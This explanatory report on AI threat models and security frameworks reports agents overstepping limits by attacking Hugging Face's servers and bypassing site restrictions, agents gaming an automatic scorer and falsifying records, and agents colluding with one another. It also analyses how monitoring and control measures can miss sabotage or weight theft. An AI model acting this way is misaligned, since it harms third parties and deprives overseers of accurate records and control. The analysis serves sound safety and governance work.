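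If monitoring misses each attempt 80 per cent of the time, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 1 per cent chance of missing all of 20 attempts. That is reassuring if the harm builds up slowly, as when an agent spoils a research project a little at a time. It is much less reassuring for theft of the weights, where one success is enough and the monitoring misses the first attempt 80 per cent of the time. The attempts may also not be independent. If every copy of the AI uses the same method, and the monitoring can't detect that method, 20 attempts are no easier to notice than one. The true chance of missing them all could be anywhere between 1 and 80 per cent.

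Showing that an agent is unlikely to attempt harm takes a great deal of testing. If an agent makes no harmful attempt in n test runs, its true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95 per cent confidence). After 10,000 clean runs, that limit is 0.03 per cent, so an agent doing 100,000 tasks a day could still make about 30 attempts a day. A test that would be more than thorough enough for one human employee is therefore only moderately informative about thousands of copies of an agent. These figures also assume that the agent behaves at work as it does in tests.

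Developers therefore add other evidence. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, begins with prior expectations based on earlier models, what training rewards, and how difficult researchers have found it to deliberately produce a subtly misaligned model. It then assesses the model's behaviour and claims that the model is unable to undermine that assessment, partly because it is unreliable on complex tasks.

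The argument from tendency therefore depends on an argument from inability, and that dependence grows more awkward as models become more reliable. The August report's equivalent is the claim that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls this the most important claim in the report, because many of the other claims rely on the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is none.

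Suppose a developer estimates the risk of harm by multiplying three probabilities, each put at 0.1, which gives a risk of 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that there is a 2 per cent chance that the model can deceive the tests behind all three estimates, and that harm would then have a 50 per cent chance of occurring. That possibility adds 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the risk, ten times the original figure, so improving any one of the three estimates would barely change the total.

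### How the threat model decides which argument is necessary

The coding agent doesn't need to open the weights file, so the company can deny it permission. The company can also limit how much data leaves the network, and it can design both measures assuming that the agent wants to steal the weights. It is natural here to base the safety argument on these safeguards, and that argument doesn't depend on the agent's motives.

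When an agent's job is safety research, the company can't prevent sabotage by restricting its permissions, because the agent needs those same permissions to do the research. A deliberately weak experiment may look exactly like an ordinary weak one, and Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that this kind of sabotage is inherently hard to detect. The company has to show that the agent can't mislead its reviewers or has no tendency to do so, or else have people repeat the most important work.

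An inability argument might be enough for a less capable model that only corrects document formatting. If the company replaces that model with the coding agent and keeps the same permissions, the argument no longer applies, even though the safeguards haven't changed.

Exclusions also matter. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on its summer 2025 models left out threats in which deliberate harm by humans plays a central role. The August 2026 report covers one of these, a person secretly training harmful behaviour into a model, and argues that the risk is low because the work would be difficult and few people would have a motive. The commentary describes this argument as unsatisfying. Even so, covering the threat is an improvement on excluding it, because readers can criticise the argument.

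### What happened in 2026

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began a test of hacking ability with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and ran their own code on its servers. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13. These figures come from Wijk and colleagues, a group of two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research.

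Many of the agents had received tasks that turned out to be impossible. They looked for a way to pass anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

OpenAI originally gave a different motive. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it said the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. The investigators considered this motive less important, since many agents were already confident that their task had no solution. They had about 1,300 records of what individual agents did, along with the reasoning each agent wrote as it worked. Investigators rarely have such good evidence of motive,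 and the best estimate still changed within weeks.

The incident changed the threat model most in its assumptions about coordination. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined it. The overall rate looks low because most of the agents that OpenAI launched never made contact, so it is little evidence of what those agents would have done if they had. The incident also changed what a company should assume about persistence. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for others, and messages remained after the agents that wrote them had stopped running. A threat model should therefore treat the whole group as the attacker, because one that describes a single copy with three days to work would leave this out.

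Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7 per cent of the records contained falsified entries, all of them apparently small tests. In the cases they saw, the agents falsified entries to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. The finding still matters because the safety arguments use such records as evidence.

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents they were investigating would have done something worse in other circumstances. Their findings therefore put no upper limit on the "possible aims" entry.

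Anthropic's incidents were smaller. It reported three on July 30, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another on August 4. Anthropic's September assessment found that each involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to conceal evidence or do anything beyond solving its exercise. In some cases, Claude tried to stop the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model may have interpreted signs that it was on the real internet in ways that let it keep believing it was in a simulation. The other was a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

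The same document says Anthropic had spent the spring hardening its systems and extending its monitoring of internal agents, but acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. The July attacks started in evaluations, which developers usually think of as a place to measure the attacker.

OpenAI published its first six cases under a new disclosure framework in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it disclosed four more, which involved financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but neither discovered nor disclosed them until months later. This weakens the argument from safeguards, because its last step requires the company to act before the harm is done. Even a monitoring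 system that detects every incident can't protect data that an agent could steal in a day if detection takes three months.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, reports that Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have and worked around restrictions on data, in some cases on sites run by US government agencies. Anthropic says the impact was minimal and rates these actions as significantly less severe than the earlier incidents. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

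Anthropic said in September that the behaviour in the cybersecurity incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. That is plausible for serious attacks. But the October report covers internal use as well as evaluations, so a company would be unwise to assume that agents overstep their limits only during hacking tests.

The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In the system card published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it describes the risk as "low rather than very low" and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents. Anthropic concluded that it had been too confident about what its models would do, but did not conclude that they were hostile.

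### How hostile should the assumed system be?

One approach is to assume that the system is deliberately working against its operators. Nobody can verify its motives, and it may be pretending when it behaves well in a test. Safeguards that would stop a determined opponent should also stop most careless agents. Shah and colleagues take this approach in their second line of defence, which is meant to prevent severe harm if training has failed to produce an aligned model. The IAEA is similarly cautious about excluding a highly capable attacker who has no apparent motive.

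The July attack strengthens this case because agents with no known grudge against Hugging Face behaved much as a hostile group would have. A company that had planned for a hostile group would have been better prepared. In the personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one.

The other approach is to base safeguards on the behaviour that developers have observed and the abilities they have measured. Anthropic tends toward this approach in its risk reports. Anthropic (2026) added a note to its April update on alignment risk clarifying that some passages covered only failures similar to those it had identified in Claude Mythos Preview, not all future failures. In the August report, Anthropic likewise argues that the misalignment it has seen is concerning but not catastrophic, and that its models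 aren't misaligned beyond trying too hard to do well at a task.

This approach helps designers find safeguards they would overlook if they thought only about hostility. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each task is solvable and to state its limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet." An agent bent on sabotage would ignore the instruction and keep to its plans even if the task were solvable. But these safeguards might restrain an agent that is desperate to pass a test, and the July attack might never have begun if the tasks had been solvable.

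Observed behaviour can also help developers find its cause. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that rewarded cheating or could have done so. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. The company had also found problems in more than 10 per cent of its training environments in a spring review. If flawed training largely explains the misbehaviour, developers can reduce the tendency by fixing the training, whereas monitoring leaves it unchanged. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

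A threat model based on observed behaviour is limited to what developers detect, in models they will soon replace. Before July, developers using this approach would have had little reason to include hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack. Outside checks help somewhat. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February sabotage report with access to the unredacted text, and it has since called for independent researchers to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents. But such investigations explain the behaviour of the model involved better than that of its successors.

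Much of the disagreement disappears once the threat specification lists aims and abilities separately. A company can then assume that an agent is hostile without assuming that it has unlimited abilities. The company can plan for the worst aim on the list, combined with the abilities it has measured and a margin for the next model.

When protecting the model weights, the company should assume the agent is working against it, because a theft would be irreversible and the agent can do its job without opening the file. In safety research, the same assumption would mean distrusting every result the agent produces, so a company that wants to use those results has to rely partly on evidence about how the agent tends to behave. It should keep testing that evidence, repeat the most important experiments by other means, and be slow to make irreversible decisions based on the agent's work.

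An AI system can cause harm without hostile aims. Stix and colleagues argue that ordinary malfunctions could lead to a loss of control even if researchers solved alignment completely. A company that assumes its agent is not hostile therefore still has to decide what the agent may access.

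## Which attackers do AI developers and laws name, and who handles the rest?

A nuclear regulator tells a power plant's operator which attackers to stop, but AI developers mostly choose for themselves. Any choice they publish appears in a frontier safety framework, a company's policy for managing the most severe risks from its models. Anthropic has listed in some detail the thieves its security should stop. Google DeepMind relates its security to RAND's classes of attacker, and OpenAI mostly describes its security measures. The European, Californian and New York rules on these frameworks don't make any government responsible for the attackers a company leaves out.

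The frameworks describe two kinds of attacker: thieves, who want a copy of the weights, and misusers, who want the model's help with something harmful, such as making a biological weapon. A misuser may need only an ordinary account. Developers usually write more about misusers, so a framework can describe attackers at length without stating which thieves the company expects to keep out.

### Anthropic's list of thieves

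Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ends with a changelog that lets readers trace how the type of attacker the company plans for has changed. ASL-3 is the stricter of the two sets of safeguards Anthropic has put into use.

| Date | Version | Thieves the policy covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Non-state attackers at ASL-3, with theft made expensive for states |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | States which attackers are in and out of scope at ASL-3; drops protection against distillation (cheap imitation of a model from its answers) at ASL-2 |
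| May 2025 | 2.2 | Excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Keeps ASL-3 protections for current models; recommends stronger security for the whole industry as models improve |

The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes the list of attackers in scope at ASL-3. The list covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes a state that targets Anthropic and develops a new method of attack. The list is close to RAND's OC3.

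In May 2025, a small edit to a footnote greatly widened the group of insiders Anthropic treated as out of scope. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". After the edit, it also excluded skilled employees acting alone, though it still promised controls against basic insider risk. Eight days later, Anthropic used ASL-3 for the first time, for Claude Opus 4, without having determined that the model needed it.

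Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. ASL-3 addressed the danger that large numbers of people would get hold of an unguarded model and use it to make weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats a model's refusals) than through theft, so the few employees who could steal a model didn't change the risk much. For models that could automate junior research work, Anthropic was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require anyone to steal the model.

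The first argument works if the thief keeps the copy, but it is weaker if the thief passes it on. One employee who leaked the weights would give everyone an unguarded model, the outcome Anthropic wanted to prevent. The danger depends on how many people end up with the model, which the number of possible thieves doesn't predict well. RAND made the opposite choice at SL3, where a company stops relying on the loyalty of its staff.

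Still, because Anthropic published the exclusion and its reasoning, outsiders can argue with both. The same forum post challenges another entry on the list, interpreting "corporate espionage teams" to include any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. AI developers rent much of their computing from companies like these, so a developer that takes the entry literally has to protect its weights from the company whose data centers hold them. Few readers would guess that from the entry's wording, and Anthropic may not have meant it. A list of attacker types leaves this kind of question open unless it also describes what access each attacker has.

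### What Anthropic now promises and what it only recommends

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the world could be less safe. These are the version 3.4 entries on theft and misuse by people.

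| What the model can do | Attackers the industry should plan for | Security recommended for the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections |
| Substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Well-resourced, well-staffed groups | Roughly SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
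| Automate the work of large, top-tier research teams | Teams backed by top-tier states, and insiders up to the chief executive | Roughly SL4, with strict internal controls | Ambitious security research and monitoring of all critical AI development |

The recommendations for the industry cover more attackers as models become more capable, and the last row includes the sophisticated insiders whom Anthropic excluded in 2025. Anthropic's own plans expand more slowly. The second row recommends that the industry build security that can stop many intelligence agencies, while Anthropic promises at least the protections it designed for non-state attackers.

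The last row also contains a mismatch. Anthropic wants developers to be able to argue that even teams backed by top-tier states couldn't cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, but it expects SL4 to be roughly enough. RAND reserved SL5 for a few targets, which would presumably include a model that could automate AI research. When Anthropic explained the rewrite, it cited RAND's doubts that a company could reach SL5 alone.

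Anthropic recommends security against the strongest plausible attackers who are "not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime", so developers inside such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats. This could save them a great deal of money if the regime lasted. But a company can't build SL4 security in a month, so if one member left, the others would be exposed to it.

A company that waits for a capability before strengthening its security also needs a clear trigger. Anthropic considers the research threshold crossed if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and the speedup seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means making two years of ordinary progress in one. If a combined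 measure of computing and efficiency normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in that year.

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the second condition isn't met if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI. That reading makes sense for detecting runaway progress but is less suited to deciding how well to guard the weights, because a thief would get the same research ability whether or not other obstacles were slowing the field.

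In the October 2026 update of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems will reach the research threshold as soon as early 2027. Its target date for a broad security upgrade, which now includes the physical security of its data centres, is July 1, 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time its systems reach the threshold, but on these dates they could reach it before the upgrade is complete.

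The roadmap also shows how quickly a company can change its view of what is feasible. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to start running models in isolated environments soon. It had not put comparable effort into the physical security to go with them. Its stated aim for current models is still to be highly protected against "most attackers", and it declines to guarantee any particular level of protection against future ones.

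### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other developers

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects every description of an attacker in the frameworks twelve developers had published by April 2026. The survey covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so most of the attackers described are misusers.

As an exception, Google DeepMind derives a level of security from a description of the attacker, as in the nuclear method, in version 3.0 of its framework (September 2025). It argues that the people whom a model would help most with such weapons have low to medium resources, and that they are unlikely to be a serious theft threat at the level of RAND's OC3. It also recommends higher security for models that could speed up or automate AI research.

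DeepMind's argument assumes that the thief and the weapon-maker are the same person. But a criminal group could steal the weights and sell them to someone who couldn't have stolen them. The argument therefore also depends on capable thieves not passing on what they take, and the history of leaked data gives little support for that.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) sets out three tiers for most risks. A model reaches the second tier for weapons when it meaningfully helps "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, create known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the third when it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can carry out the whole process through connected equipment without a human. OpenAI may treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out.

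These descriptions are about misusers. OpenAI introduces its security programme differently, by listing the certifications it follows and describing layered controls for "network, device, and personnel risks". Its measures for unreleased weights include encryption, monitoring and approval by several people. These are sensible, but an outsider can't tell from this list whether OpenAI thinks they would stop only a criminal group or also a state.

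OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, also bases security requirements on a model's capabilities. According to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 version required security controls for models with "High" capabilities but had not yet specified the response to "Critical" ones, the next level up. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework.

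Pausing was a reasonable but expensive response. A company that had specified the next level of protection in advance might have had some of it ready.

Other developers vary widely in how they describe misusers. The most specific description in Zhang's survey is from Magic, which builds coding models. Its 2024 policy describes a malicious actor with three months, $1 million of computing and the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate. Amazon describes a "moderately skilled actor" with an undergraduate-level understanding of cyberattacks. Microsoft distinguishes low-skilled, medium-skilled and expert actors, partly by education. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an actor for weapons or cyberattacks.

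### What the EU, California and New York require

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company policies like these as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The three laws differ in whether they require a company to name an attacker.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a design basis threat. Signing it is voluntary, but doing so gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Each signatory sets a security goal that specifies which threat actors its measures should stop. The goal must include outsiders without state backing, insiders and any other attackers the company expects, and reflect the models' current and likely future capabilities. The Code treats a model that copies itself out of the company or sabotages its work as a form of insider threat.

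The Code leaves the hardest decision, whether to plan for attacks by states, to each company, though a company that expects a state to attack can't properly leave that state out. The security goal depends partly on which attackers the company expects, so what it knows about attackers affects how much protection it must build. A developer with little information might in good faith set a lower goal than one that had already caught a spy.

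SB 53, a transparency law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by internal or external parties. "Internal or external parties" covers every attacker, and the law does not require the developer to choose a specific one.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have required reasonable protections against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated actors, but didn't define "sophisticated". The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

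| Rule | Must the company name an attacker? | What it must provide |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it signs | A security goal that names threat actors, and measures that meet the goal |
| SB 53 | No | A published description of how it secures unreleased weights |
| RAISE Act | No | A description of its protections; the 2025 text mentioned sophisticated actors |

OpenAI uses its governance framework both as its published framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of the framework it must have under the Code. Because the public version is a summary, the version for the EU's AI Office may describe thieves more fully. Some secrecy is reasonable, but OpenAI could publish the kinds of thief it plans for and withhold the numbers, as the NRC does for nuclear plants.

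California's penalties may discourage companies from naming an attacker. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Suppose one company promises to encrypt its weights and another promises to stop organised criminals. If such criminals steal both companies' weights, the first company can show that it kept its promise, but the second may have broken its own. The second company took a greater legal risk by telling the public more.

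A $1 million fine is small for a company of this size, so the effect may be slight. Lawmakers could reduce the effect further by penalising companies for failing to build what they said they would, rather than for every successful attack.

### How the frameworks score

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and four colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk management, published a study comparing twelve companies' frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and provided supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement with each of the 780 scores.

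Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score an imaginary company would get if it adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
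| Treating risks, including security | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company with the median score could therefore triple it without inventing any new practices. Even the best practices for analysis fall well short of what the researchers wanted, which suggests a different problem there.

For security, Stelling and colleagues look for a risk threshold, such as whether a model can give a novice substantial help with a weapon, linked to a protection threshold, such as whether the weights would withstand an OC3 operation. If a model crosses the risk threshold, the company must meet the protection threshold or stop. The company should also explain why the protection threshold keeps the remaining risk below a stated maximum.

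Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining the maximum risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Even if a company promised SL3 for a dangerous model and delivered it, nobody could judge whether SL3 was enough. The American nuclear rules also lack a measurable limit on acceptable risk.

Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had been weakened without a clear justification. By that standard, Anthropic's exclusion of insiders was relatively well documented. The researchers warn that companies that measure their risk against competitors' could lower their standards together. Anthropic's 2026 policy, which came after the study, allows more of these comparisons. If a comparison is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a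 body meant to represent the public interest.

The scores measure whether a commitment appears in the document, not how good it is, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. A company with excellent security and a vague policy would score badly, but that is close to the right result for outsiders who have to rely on the policy.

Zhang adds that there has been little testing of how well the frameworks work in practice, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. It is also unclear whether companies would keep to the frameworks under pressure.

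### Describing the people who might misuse a model

The practice of naming an attacker is spreading from security to misuse. The UK AI Security Institute advises developers to first state what their safeguards must achieve and then collect evidence about them. It says the statement should cover the outcomes to prevent, the people who might try to cause them and the assumptions behind both.

Zhang proposes describing those people by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Most of these resemble the attributes that RAND uses for thieves. Separating technical skill from knowledge of the field is particularly useful for weapons threats, because a good programmer may know no biology and a virologist may be unable to modify a model. They would need different kinds of help, so a test designed for one would suit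 the other poorly.

Even a simple testing choice depends on the attacker. Developers often report whether a model succeeds at least once in k attempts, and Zhang asks whether 5 or 100 attempts better reflects what an attacker could afford. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 3 per cent of attempts, the attempts are independent, and the attacker can recognise a success. The chance of at least one success is

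1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14 per cent for 5 attempts, and 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent for 100.

A developer could call the same model fairly safe or almost certain to succeed, depending on how many attempts it assumed the attacker would have the patience to make. Five attempts might be a generous assumption if each required weeks in a laboratory, but 100 would be far too few if each took a minute on a computer.

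The choice of participants in a trial matters just as much. Zhang describes a study published in March 2026 by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, in which novices answered questions on biosecurity topics. Those with access to leading AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only internet search. This is useful evidence for a threat model about novices, but it provides little evidence about a team that already includes a virologist, whom the same models might help much less or with different tasks.

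Zhang wants developers to commit to these assumptions about the attacker before testing, as medical researchers register a trial's design in advance. Otherwise, a developer that dislikes a result can decide afterwards that the test assumed an attacker that was too strong.

This is most urgent for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their developers can't withdraw the model or watch what people do with it, though they don't need to worry about theft. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, divides the people who might use such a model into four types.

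| Type | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model and use tools that others have published |
| Skilled developers | Modify the model on one machine with public tools |
| Professional teams | Retrain the whole model and build systems around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Match a developer's expertise, data and computing |

An open release reaches all four types of attacker at once, and they can't be considered separately. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, and an ordinary user can then download it. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that developers should judge an open-weight model by what the most capable of these attackers could make it do, and set lower thresholds for dangerous abilities than they would for a model that stays on the company's servers.

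A developer can still exclude people by releasing the model in stages. Tse and colleagues sort models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone for no release. They give Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The set of possible attackers grew with each stage.

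How much risk is acceptable also depends on defences outside the company, such as checks by firms that sell synthetic DNA. The same model could fall on either side of the threshold as those defences improve or weaken. This is reasonable in principle, but the developer's decision then depends on the work of people it doesn't control, and it can't undo the release if their work gets worse.

### Who is responsible for stronger attackers?

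The IAEA's nuclear security guidance also covers attackers beyond the design basis threat. It has each government set a threat threshold above which the State has primary responsibility for protection. Operators may still have to help, for example by raising the alarm and slowing the attack until the army arrives, but they don't have to build a force that could defeat the attackers.

Under 10 CFR 50.13, an applicant for a US reactor licence need not provide design features or other measures specifically to protect the plant from attack by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or another person. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted the rule in 1967, after a local objector argued during the licensing of the Turkey Point reactors in Florida that the plant should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba. The commission reasoned that defending the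 country was the armed forces' job and that a power company could not reasonably do it.

The line is blurry because a terrorist group could be both an "enemy of the United States" and the well-armed attacker in the design basis threat. In practice, the NRC has asked what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defeat. That keeps the operator's duty achievable, but it bases the threshold on the guards' ability rather than the size of the danger. Critics such as Lyman can fairly ask whether the government is ready to deal with everything above that threshold.

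AI companies face the same limit on what a private organisation can do, and they reach it at roughly RAND's SL5. But when they exclude an attacker from their safeguards, as Anthropic does by placing targeted state operations outside the scope of ASL-3, no government agency takes on the duty of stopping that attacker as a result.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examined seven American systems for enforcing security in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concluded that such a system needs a capable body in charge, security requirements, a way to check compliance and a way to enforce it. Systems that did one of these badly had more frequent security gaps. The study then described four options for AI.

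| Option | Who would take part | Likely level of security | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | All developers of high-risk models | High, including goals for protection against states | High |
| Approval for sales to the federal government | Developers that want government business | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Low |
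| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that choose to cooperate | Low | Low |

The first option most resembles the nuclear system. Congress would pass a law, and a new institute in the Commerce Department would set requirements, inspect companies and test their defences. The regulator could name the attacker, so companies wouldn't have to make a choice they have a financial interest in getting wrong. But unlike nuclear regulation, this option would require private companies to meet goals for protection against states. Companies probably couldn't meet the strictest of those goals unless the government did part of the work.

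The fourth option would provide that missing help. Mitch and colleagues suggest that agencies share intelligence with developers, help write standards, and open government programmes for testing defences and vetting staff. Each measure would fill a gap that companies can't easily fill themselves. For example, a developer can't tap a foreign intelligence service's communications to find out whether the service is targeting it. But this option is voluntary, and the researchers expect it to improve security only in particular areas and at companies that cooperate.

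The options could be combined, and probably have to be for the strongest attackers. If a regulator required companies to defend against a state but offered no intelligence or vetting, the companies would probably fail. An agency that offered help without requirements would mostly reach companies that already took security seriously.

Even a willing government couldn't simply copy the nuclear arrangement. Soldiers can retake a power plant after the guards have lost, because the reactor is still there. But once a state has copied a weights file, sending help can't make the weights secret again. The government would have to act before the theft, through warnings, vetting and deterrence, so it would need to know in advance which attackers each company had left out of its security plans.

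## What does too much protection cost?

A company that leaves the strongest attackers out of its plans saves money on guards and equipment. It also avoids other drawbacks of strict security, which can slow research, reduce the number of people able to check that research, and block legitimate users. Strict security can also push staff into shortcuts that weaken it and draw attention away from more likely attacks. There is good evidence about spending, because auditors track it, and some evidence about blocked users, because developers count refusals. For slower research and weaker checking at AI companies, almost the only evidence is expert opinion.

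A safeguard is excessive when its cost outweighs the harm it prevents, but that harm is harder to measure than the cost. The US Department of Energy spent years arguing about both, and government auditors recorded much of the argument.

### The Energy Department's changing threat

The department owns the sites where contractors build nuclear weapons and store the material for them, and it writes its own design basis threat for those sites. The version in force on September 11, 2001 dated from 1999, and officials soon recognised it was obsolete.

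Within hours of the attacks, the sites moved to a higher state of alert, which involved nearly 30 extra measures such as more guards on duty and more vehicle inspections. *Nuclear Security* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the unplanned cost at between $18,000 and nearly $200,000 a week for each site, mostly in overtime. At the top of that range, a site would spend about $10 million a year.

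The department's inspector general also found that the overtime had tired the guards, and that sites had trouble keeping staff, trained less and ran fewer mock attacks. One site had to delay buying the weapons its guards needed to stop armoured vehicles, because the alert had used up the money. Most sites never tested the new measures with the computer models and full-scale exercises they used for their ordinary defences. Officials believed that the extra guards deterred attackers, but the department couldn't tell how much the new measures had improved security.

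In October 2001, the Secretary of Energy ordered every site to plan to keep attackers from reaching the material at all. Some sites estimated that full compliance would cost between $30 million and $200 million, and an official at one site expected to need as many as 30 full-scale exercises a year. The sites never finished the work, partly because of the cost and partly because they disagreed about what the order meant.

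Meanwhile, the department took 21 months and four drafts to write a new design basis threat, then replaced it three times in just over five years.

| Date | Threat, compared with the previous version | Deadline for sites |
|---|---|---|
| May 2003 | Larger | End of fiscal year 2006 |
| October 2004 | Larger | October 2008 |
| November 2005 | Smaller | End of 2008 at most sites |
| August 2008 | Generally smaller and less capable | None |

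Cost influenced these threats from the start. Officials at all levels told GAO that concern about resources played a large role in the 2003 version, and some called it the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat the department could afford. At most sites, the 2003 threat was smaller than the one the intelligence agencies had described. The department gave a different reason for this, saying that the intelligence estimate covered the worst case worldwide over ten years, whereas its own document covered the next five years in the United States. GAO was not persuaded, because the new intelligence estimate, unlike the 1998 one, did not distinguish between attacks at home and abroad.

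The 2004 threat was more demanding. It required guards to repel a force close in size to the 19 attackers of September 11, according to *Transforming US Strategic Posture and Weapons Complex* (2009) by POGO, a watchdog group that had long criticised the department. POGO says the department dropped this version in 2005 because it would have cost too much.

The IAEA also lets governments consider cost, but as a separate step. When the department assumes fewer terrorists because of its budget, a site's managers can't tell whether the enemy has become weaker or money is short. Some officials in the Energy and Defense Departments made a related objection in 2004, that the department shouldn't adjust the number of attackers to suit the target.

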